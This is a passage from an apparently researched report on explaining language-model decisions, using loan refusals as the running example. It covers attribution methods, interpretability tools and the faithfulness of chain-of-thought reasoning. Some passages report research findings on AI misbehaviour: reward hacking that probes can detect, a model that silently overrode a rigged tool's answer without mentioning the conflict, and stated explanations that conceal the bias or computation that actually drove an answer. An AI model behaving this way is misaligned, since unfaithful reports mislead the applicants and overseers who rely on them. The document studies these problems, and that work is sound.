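Some researchers conclude that faithfulness is one property and that existing measures are poor at detecting it. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four measures, including infidelity, on decision trees that processed simple artificial images. They could read the explanation directly from each tree, so every measure should have given it a perfect score, but even the best was off by 30%. They judged current measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, report the opposite failure, in which explanations unrelated to how a model reached its answers can pass most faithfulness tests.

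The poor infidelity score in the decision-tree experiment may not show that the measure is faulty. A tree shows which pixels it checked for a given image, but saying how much each one mattered requires a further rule. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a standard rule based on how well each check separates the training examples, whereas infidelity is based on how much the output changes when a pixel changes. An explanation could therefore be correct by their rule and still score poorly on infidelity.

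Shanklin and colleagues would call this requirement incomplete. "Accurately represent the model" specifies what an explanation has to match but not what the explanation claims. Letters A and B support this view, because the two measures disagree on them even though every probability is exact. But the argument covers only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. Shanklin and colleagues selected only measures that test explanations against the model's behaviour, so they were bound to find that the measures share that standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation disagrees with them about what faithfulness means, and a better choice of measure would not resolve that disagreement.

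A third view is that faithfulness is sometimes the wrong goal. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) proved that, for one broad class of graph neural networks, the only perfectly faithful explanation of how the model classified a graph is the entire graph. The equivalent in lending would be to explain a refusal by sending the applicant their whole application. The proof covers only perfect faithfulness, and it does not apply to networks that first select part of the input and then decide from that part alone. Azzolin and colleagues add that a designer can trade some faithfulness for a shorter, more informative explanation, which is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's view that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its use.

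## Attributions: which parts of the input moved the output

Researchers mostly compute attributions for language models using attention weights, integrated gradients, LIME or Shapley values. These methods measure different things, so they can give different numbers for the same loan refusal even when each is applied correctly.

### Attention weights

Attention weights require the least extra computation of any attribution method because the model already computes them. People who use them as attributions assume that a large weight on a word such as "late" means the word caused the answer.

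In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. Their version had a single attention step near the end. They first compared how attention and gradients ranked the words. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across the datasets. They then looked for different attention weights that left the answer unchanged. In one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01.

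The correlation with gradients was much higher, at 0.50 to 0.79, in a simpler network that didn't mix neighbouring words before the attention step. This suggests that mixing causes much of the problem, and large language models mix positions in every layer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes them with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained new networks to match the original network's predictions while assigning high attention weights to different words. They succeeded, although the weights usually changed less than in Jain and Wallace's test.

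They then gave each set of weights to a simple model that processed each word without its context. On hospital records of diabetes, this model scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.50 with weights from the new networks and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide one explanation among several, but they also confirm that networks can reach the same answers with different attention. That is a serious problem for a lender that wants to give an applicant *the* reason for a refusal. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes later arguments that attention's usefulness as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

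### Integrated gradients

Gradients, which measure sensitivity to small changes, are misleading where the output has levelled off. If a model's risk score rises with credit use up to 60% and then stays flat, the gradient at 87% is zero, and credit use gets none of the blame for a refusal it helped cause. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information:

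IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here x is the actual input, b is the baseline and F is the model's output. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), so each is a share of the difference between this applicant's output and the baseline's.

The main weakness is the choice of baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest setting the numbers that represent each word to zero, but the result doesn't correspond to any real sentence. They also recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but no loan applicant is obviously neutral. In the toy scoring model, changing the reference borrower changed the main reason for the refusal.

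The straight line that integrated gradients follow from the baseline to the input is also a choice. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 at the baseline and rise to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attribute the output's whole change of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line. Shapley values attribute half of the change to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result "seems somewhat subjective".

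### LIME

Integrated gradients require access to the model's internals. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, requires only its outputs. The program deletes random words from the text many times, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a simple linear model that imitates the results. It chooses the linear model g that minimizes:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

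- z is an altered version of the text x, and the sum covers all the versions.
- f(z) is the real model's output, such as the probability of "deny", and g(z) is the imitation's.
- π(z) gives more weight to versions close to the original. D is the distance between the two texts, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
- Ω(g) is a penalty that limits how many words g can use.

The attributions are the weights in g. A weight of 0.3 on "late" means that, in the imitation, the word adds 0.3 to the probability of "deny" for texts similar to this one.

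Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost only in the atheism group. A validator could use LIME to check whether a loan model relies on the wording of a form.

LIME is less reliable when the model's behaviour changes sharply near the input. If a short history and high credit use raise the risk only in combination, a linear imitation has no term for the combination. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest reporting how well the imitation fits. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adds that LIME chooses its weighting by rule of thumb, so its attributions may not add up to the model's output, or a factor's attribution may fall when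 the model relies on it more.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the factors in the file, and the winnings are the change in the model's output. For n factors, the value of factor i is:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

- S is a group of factors that doesn't include i, and |S| is its size. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one.
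- v(S) is the model's output when only the factors in S are present.
- The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

The number is therefore the factor's average effect over every order in which someone could add the factors.

Take the example applicant and a new scoring model, in which two factors interact. The reference is a borrower with none of the applicant's four problems. A short history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, which is the total that the toy model converted into a probability, but neither adds anything without the other. The late payment adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. For short history, the calculation is:

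| Factors already present | Share of orderings | What short history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 1/12 | 4 |
| Credit use and late payment | 1/12 | 4 |
| Credit use and inquiries | 1/12 | 4 |
| Credit use, late payment and inquiries | 1/4 | 4 |
| Any group without credit use | 1/2 | 0 |

The average is 2. Credit use also gets 2 by the same reasoning, the late payment gets 3 and the inquiries get 2.5. The four values add up to 9.5, the whole difference between the applicant and the reference borrower. Deciding which of the four a refusal notice should name is a legal question.

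Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: the values sum to the model's output, anything absent from the input gets zero, and a factor's value never falls when its contribution rises. But the proof assumes a definition of v(S), the model's output when only the factors in S are known, and the model still needs some value for the missing part of the file.

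*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two common ways to replace a factor that has been removed from the input. The first uses values from a reference group, regardless of the rest of the file. The second uses only values that are likely given the remaining factors. The two methods agree only if the factors are statistically independent. Suppose a model uses late payments and ignores late fees, but every borrower with one has the other. The first method gives late fees zero credit. The second splits the credit equally between them, because knowing about the fee reveals the late payment. A lender using the second method could therefore report a factor that its model never used.

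Lundberg and Lee use the second choice to define SHAP, which applies Shapley values to model predictions. But to make the calculation manageable, they suggest assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to the first choice. Two lenders that both report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed different things.

### When the output is a text

Computing an attribution for generated text requires choosing a number to explain. For a one-word answer, the obvious choice is the probability of "deny". *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) instead explains the difference between the model's score for the token it produced and its score for an alternative. In lending, this would separate the facts that favoured "deny" over "approve" from the parts of the prompt that only made a one-word answer likely.

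For longer answers, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* fixes the whole response and measures how its probability changes when parts of the prompt change. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) generate a new answer to each altered prompt and score how similar in meaning it is to the original. This works without token probabilities, but it could be a poor choice for loan memos, because two memos that discuss the same facts at length may score as similar even if one recommends approval and the other refusal.

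Standard tests may not show whether a method explains the intended output. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested gradient-based attributions on six models by deleting the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how much the probability of the correct next word fell. In most settings, two methods that did not take that word into account scored as well as or better than methods aimed at it. A good score on such a test may show only that a method finds tokens that matter for the text in general.

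A memo also consists of hundreds of tokens, each with its own attribution. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compute attributions at every step and combine them, but note that noise can build up across steps. They tested several methods on versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their method did well when they removed important words, but no method was consistently best when they kept only those words.

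Tokens also depend on each other much more than the columns of a table do. Deleting only "late" from the sentence about the missed payment leaves broken English, the kind of unusual input that makes deletion tests hard to interpret. *Probabilistic Attribution* found that results depended on whether the tester masked or replaced tokens.

An attribution may not hold if a fact is reworded or moved within the prompt. Shapley values average over the orders in which facts are *added*, but each fact keeps its place in the prompt, so they don't show whether the late payment would have mattered less in the last sentence than in the first. To find out, a lender has to rearrange the prompt and repeat the calculation. The attribution method can also be biased toward certain words or positions, which *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) traces to the method, the type of model and the random seed used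 in training.

A language model that picks tokens at random can give different answers to the same prompt. Naudot and colleagues show that this breaks the guarantee that Shapley values add up. In the full sum, the output for each partial set of facts appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel only if the model gives the same output both times. Storing the first answer and reusing it restores the guarantee but makes the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging several answers reduces the noise but doesn't restore the guarantee. A lender that can read the probability of "deny" directly avoids most of this problem.

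### The cost of exact values, and cheaper substitutes

Computing exact Shapley values for n tokens takes up to 2^n runs of the model, one for each combination of tokens. A program that doesn't store its results takes about n × 2^n runs, because it recomputes the same combinations for each token. For the applicant's four factors, that is 64 runs instead of 16. Chain of thought makes each run slower and more expensive.

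Naudot and colleagues scored whole facts instead of tokens in a test where GPT-4.1 mini had to name a likely disease from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms. They tried two further shortcuts. Leave-one-out removes one fact at a time from the full prompt. A sliding window computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring facts at a time, while keeping all the others in the prompt, and averages the results for facts that fall in several windows.

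Each shortcut changes the numbers for the example applicant, even though the scoring model is the same:

| Method | Model runs | Short history | Credit use | Late payment | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 16 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| History and credit use merged into one field | 8 | 4 together | 4 together | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Sliding window of two facts | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
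| Leave-one-out | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |

Merging history and credit use keeps the total correct, but the merged field becomes the largest factor, and its value doesn't show how much each part contributed. History and credit use contribute equally, but the sliding window gives credit use a higher attribution only because it is in the middle of the list. Leave-one-out counts the interaction twice, since removing either fact eliminates the whole 4.

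In the symptom experiment, leave-one-out matched the full Shapley calculation less consistently than the sliding window did. The full calculation with stored answers was the most consistent. Naudot and colleagues used only one model and intended the experiment mainly as an illustration.

Sampling also reduces the amount of computation. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP works like LIME, but its weights make the fitted numbers equal the Shapley values if the program tries every combination of factors. With four factors, a version with one or three present gets twice the weight of a version with two. In practice, the program tries only a sample of combinations, so the result contains random error and can change from run to run.

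*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, describes exact Shapley values as intractable for inputs of thousands of tokens. Besides Kernel SHAP, it describes FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict the attributions directly. FastSHAP is quick once trained, but it gives the lender another opaque model to validate. *TokenShapley* (2025) notes that exact Shapley values take far less computation for nearest-neighbour models, which base a prediction on the most similar stored examples. Those values would apply to a language model only as far as a nearest-neighbour model imitated it well.

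### Instability and disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient methods on the same predictions. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 columns, than on a criminal justice dataset with seven, possibly because there were more factors to rank.

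Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each attribution method ranked highest in short news texts. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank in both lists. The model was a small recurrent network, so the figure may not apply to current language models. When LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large patches of an image, they shared 95% of their top patches. This is indirect evidence that scoring whole facts rather than single words would also reduce disagreement, at least between those two methods.

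They also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often saw methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which one explanation counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against it. In 86% of responses to a separate exercise, participants either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

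Krishna and colleagues worry that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* instead argues that asking which method is correct usually makes little sense, because the methods rest on different assumptions. The example of the smaller of two inputs supports this view, since integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree even though neither contains an error. Different baselines could also explain why the bankruptcy's attribution changed sign between the two explanations. But different assumptions can't explain why a single method gives different answers when applied twice to the same model and input.

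Kancharla found this kind of variation in Kernel SHAP in a comparison that used the model DistilBERT and film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. The scores also shifted with small changes in the formatting of the input and in the background data that replaced missing words. Kancharla reported no figures, so the size of the variation is unclear.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tested how consistently attention weights rank tokens by importance in DistilBERT. It compared ten variants of the model, made by adding small random changes to the attention parameters. For 88% of pairs of neighbouring tokens, the order of importance differed between variants more than 10% of the time. "Extremely" and "poor" swapped places half the time. The average rank correlation between variants was 0.64.

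Fine-tuning the model from five different random seeds, instead of adding artificial noise, gave much better results. Only 14.5% of pairs were that unstable, and the correlation was about 0.96. This result is more relevant to a lender, which might retrain a model every few months but wouldn't add random noise to it. It may not hold for other methods, though. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites earlier work in which SHAP and integrated gradients varied considerably between copies of a model trained from different seeds.

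A lender can measure some of this instability by computing the same attribution several times and checking whether the leading factors change. If they do, a larger sample or fewer, broader factors may help. But repeating the calculation won't reveal a badly chosen baseline, because every run uses the same one.

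## Explanations from a model's internals and training data

An attribution relates a model's input to its output without describing the computation in between. If the sentence about reduced working hours makes "deny" more likely, an attribution can show by how much, but not whether the model treated the sentence as a sign of low income, an insecure job or something else. Other methods examine activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer.

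### Probes and activation patching

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. A researcher could build one for the applicant's sex by running the model on several thousand loan files from people whose sex is on record, saving the activations at one layer, and fitting a logistic regression to them. The probe then works like the toy scoring model, with thousands of internal numbers in place of the four columns. If the probe predicts sex well on new files that never mention it, the activations contain clues to it. Probes take so little compute that they can run constantly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

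A successful probe doesn't show that the model used the information. Activation patching tests that by replacing an internal value and checking whether the output changes. The researcher takes two versions of a loan file, the original with a late payment and an edited one with none, and saves the activations from the edited file. The model then runs on the original file, but at one layer and one position in the text the researcher overwrites its activations with the saved ones. The result is the share of the gap between the two files that the swap closes:

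share = (s_original − s_patched) / (s_original − s_edited)

Here s is the model's score for "deny" minus its score for "approve". In the earlier example, where the probabilities were 0.83 and 0.14, s_original is 1.78. Suppose the edited file gives −0.60 and the patched run gives 0.59. The swap closes half the gap, so about half of the late payment's effect passes through that location. The shares for different locations don't have to add up to 100%, because the same information often passes through several of them. The researcher still doesn't know what the numbers at that location represent.

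### Splitting activations into features

Those numbers are hard to read directly because a single neuron, one of the model's internal units, often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites a list of activations, h, as a sum of features:

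h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

- d₁ is the first feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as h. The constant c is another such list.
- f₁ is how active the first feature is on this input. For almost all features it is zero.

Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the size of the f values. A larger penalty leaves fewer features active, which makes the sum easier to read but less accurate.

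The features come without names, so researchers read the texts on which each one is active and choose a label, such as "missed payments". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that nobody could do this by hand for millions of features, and uses a language model to write and score the labels.

Some researchers doubt that this extra network is necessary. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for InceptionV1, an image model that supplied much of the early evidence. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata believes the same approach can explain most neurons in much larger models, but calls this a working hypothesis.

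### One answer traced from input to output

An attribution graph links features into paths from the input to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) developed the method on an 18-layer model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One prompt in the second paper was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model might have memorized the answer from similar sentences or worked it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

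To find out, Lindsey and colleagues used a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace the original's neurons. For this prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns and added an error term wherever the replacement's numbers differed from the original's. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer, and dropped the links that contributed little. Finally, they labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand.

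The graph contained the two-step path. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", features for "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital, and the "Texas" and capital-naming features together promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operated alongside the two steps.

So far this described only the replacement model. To test it on the original, the researchers changed groups of features that they had already labelled:

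| Change inside the original model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives a word that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most convincing, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not produce "Sacramento". The researchers took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

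This example was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Nobody can interpret the graphs' error terms. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph could show that information about a late payment reached the end of a loan prompt, but not why attention moved it there.

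The strength of a path can also be a poor guide to what would change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to have odd habits, including putting chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the path through the habit features was weak, and ordinary cooking features contributed more. Yet suppressing the habit features changed the answer to "vegetables". A factor with a weak path in the graph could likewise decide the outcome of a loan application.

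### Turning activations into text

Newer tools produce output that is easier to read than a graph. One of them, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts in a model's middle layers by using the average sensitivity of later computation to earlier activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably picked up intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, though they present it as preliminary.

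Other tools produce descriptions in sentences, whereas most probes return only a number or a single token. *LatentQA*, for example, trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training needs examples with known answers, which researchers have only when they already know what the activations contain.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of the model together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns a list of activations into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. As Anthropic explains in a summary of the work, nobody can check the description directly because nobody knows what the activations really encode, so a description counts as good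 if it allows an accurate reconstruction. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. On three Claude models, the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could in principle raise this score by developing a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

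The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify something that affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

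A third check compares the descriptions with the results of other methods. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out its own answer before the tool replied, and an attribution graph supported this. An explaining model could similarly give the reason it expected for a refusal instead of the one on the scoring model's list.

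The main weakness is that the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more accurate than specifics, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes. Themes are useful to an investigator looking for leads, but a refusal letter needs specific reasons. For an applicant with one late card payment, "trouble with repayments" may be the right theme, but "missed two mortgage payments" would be false.

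These accuracy checks also cover only claims about the input, which researchers can compare with the text, so they can't test claims about how the model reasoned.

### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that the team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now bases monitors of its deployed models on tools that do this, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

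One reason to examine a model's internals is that its written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly and measuring the results. Not everyone in the field agrees, as Cammarata's optimism about neurons shows, but two leading teams have turned away from the kind of complete account that would make explaining a single decision routine. A refusal letter has to be right about one applicant, whereas a monitor can be useful even if it is often wrong about individual cases, as long as people investigate what it flags.

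### Tracing an output to training examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would differ if its training data had been different. The direct way to find out is to remove one past loan, train the model again and compare the outputs. An influence function avoids the retraining by estimating the result from the finished model:

change from removing example z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

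- n is the number of training examples.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's error on example z with respect to its weights.
- H is a table of second derivatives of the average training error. It measures how firmly the data as a whole holds the weights in place.
- ∇f is how sensitive the output, such as the score for "deny", is to each weight.

A simple example is a model consisting of one number, the default rate estimated from 200 past loans. If 30 of them defaulted, the estimate is 0.15. With half the squared error as the measure of error, H and ∇f are both 1, and ∇L for a defaulted loan is 0.15 − 1 = −0.85. The formula predicts that removing one defaulted loan lowers the estimate by 0.85 / 200, or 0.425 percentage points. Recalculating the estimate from the other 199 loans gives a drop of 0.427 percentage points.

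In a large language model, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has brought the error to a minimum, which is rarely true of such models. Anthropic's researchers have nevertheless done the calculation for very large models.

A refused applicant would get a ranked list of past borrowers whose files made the refusal more likely. The applicant couldn't check it, and the lender could hardly share it without exposing other customers' finances. Each borrower on the list would usually have had only a small effect, as in the example, and no entry would be a fact about the applicant. The list would be more useful to a validator. If the bank had wrongly recorded the loans at the top as defaults, the applicant would have good grounds to contest the decision.

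Researchers can also find faulty training data by reading text descriptions of a model's internal representations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw from the descriptions that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. They suspected a particular mistake in the training data, searched for it, and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies. Explaining a pattern of behaviour like this is easier than explaining a single answer.

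### Explaining one refused loan

Some researchers have started to apply these methods to finance. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) covers credit risk analysis, bias detection and the control of hallucinations (false statements that a model generates). It distinguishes observing a model's internals from intervening on them, and promotes intervention as a way to adjust outputs with less manual work. That could help a bank correct a model, but adjusting a feature until the answer changes from "deny" to "approve" produces a new decision. The adjustment explains the original decision only if the bank can say what the feature represents and which facts in the applicant's file activated it. Golec and AlabdulJalil describe mechanisms used in credit research, including LIME, SHAP and instruction tuning (further training on examples of instructions and answers), none of which examines a model's activations.

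Access is the first obstacle for a lender that rents a model through an interface. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws attribution graphs for popular models with public weights, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for some open models. But running the same loan file through an open model would not explain the rented model's answer. The lender could ask the provider to do the analysis, but would then depend on the provider's account of its own product.

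Even with the model's weights, the lender would have a lot of work to do. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though checking it can take longer. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applications a month and the method works on a quarter of them, as it did on the prompts in their study. Analysts would spend 250 to 500 hours on those 250 cases before any checking, and would have no explanation for the other 750. The success rate could well be lower, because loan files are much longer than the one-sentence prompt about Dallas.

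The unexplained remainder is also hard to interpret. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance in the activations unexplained, but this doesn't mean the description covers 70% of the reasons for a decision. The missing part might be irrelevant to the loan, or it might contain the deciding factor. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their graphs could easily miss the computation that matters in a safety audit, and the same applies to a lending decision.

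Even a correct graph explains a decision in terms of features, which an applicant can't check. If it shows that a feature labelled "financial strain" drove the refusal, the applicant has no way to dispute that label, which is someone's summary of the texts on which the feature is active. The lender has to trace the feature back to something in the file, such as a late payment or a sentence about reduced hours, then change that fact and run the model again to confirm the link. The evidence for the stated reason then comes from changing the input, a test the lender could have run without the graph.

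The graph helps most when it suggests a test nobody would have thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions reveal traits the model can infer from context, such as a user's gender or occupation. If descriptions of loan files repeatedly mentioned the applicant's gender, a validator could suppress that information inside the model and see whether decisions changed. Editing the files would be harder, since the clues might be scattered through an applicant's job title, spending and way of writing.

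## Self-explanations: whether the reasons a model states are the ones it acted on

A lender that can't examine a model's internals can still ask the model why it refused an applicant. This takes one more prompt, and the applicant can read the answer. There are three ways to get such an explanation, and they differ in whether the stated reasons could have affected the decision.

The lender can have the model write a chain of thought before it answers. Because that text becomes part of the model's input, it may contribute to the refusal.

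Alternatively, the lender can ask for the decision first and a justification afterwards. The justification can't have caused the refusal, because the model wrote it later. The model can draw on numbers it computed while processing the file, but nothing forces the new text to describe how those numbers led to "deny".

The lender can also ask the model for figures, and might get "90% confident; inquiries 40%, late payment 35%, credit use 25%". These figures are more generated text, and nobody changed any inputs to obtain them, though they look like an attribution. The stated 90% also isn't the probability the model gave to "deny", which was 0.83 in the earlier example. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) cites recent work in which models' decisions conflicted with their stated confidence.

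### What training rewards

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Many explanations of loan refusals mention late payments, so the model learns to mention them too, whether or not they affect its own decisions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

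Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers. The raters see only the text, so they can reward an explanation for being convincing but cannot check whether it matches the computation that produced the answer.

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, are trained further with rewards for correct final answers. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that this training does not reward correct intermediate steps or stating the real reasoning. Two chains that end in the same correct answer earn the same reward, even if one omits the factor that determined the answer. The training can still produce informative text when writing out the steps helps the model get the answer right.

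### Planted biases and damaged reasoning

Most later work builds on an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who planted a bias in multiple-choice prompts, for example by putting the correct answer in the same position in every worked example. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave other reasons for these answers. The researchers checked 426 explanations of biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

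This shows that the reasoning omitted something important, but not whether the answer depended on the reasoning the model gave. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested that by altering the model's chain of thought, using an assistant model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence and the original model continued from there.

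In one problem, the model had to find what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. Its original reasoning gave the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer to that problem clearly depended on the written steps.

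The dependence varied a great deal between tasks. In four of the eight sets, the share of damaged chains that led to a different answer was roughly:

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer changed after cutting | Answer changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
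| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer no matter how its reasoning was altered. On the logic questions, reasoning barely improved accuracy but changed many answers, so a lender couldn't conclude from nearly unchanged accuracy that the reasoning had no effect.

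Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without it. They caution that reasoning that had no effect on an answer might still correctly describe how the model reached it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) warns that even when an answer depends on the written reasoning, the model may also have used reasoning it didn't write down.

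### Hints in reasoning models

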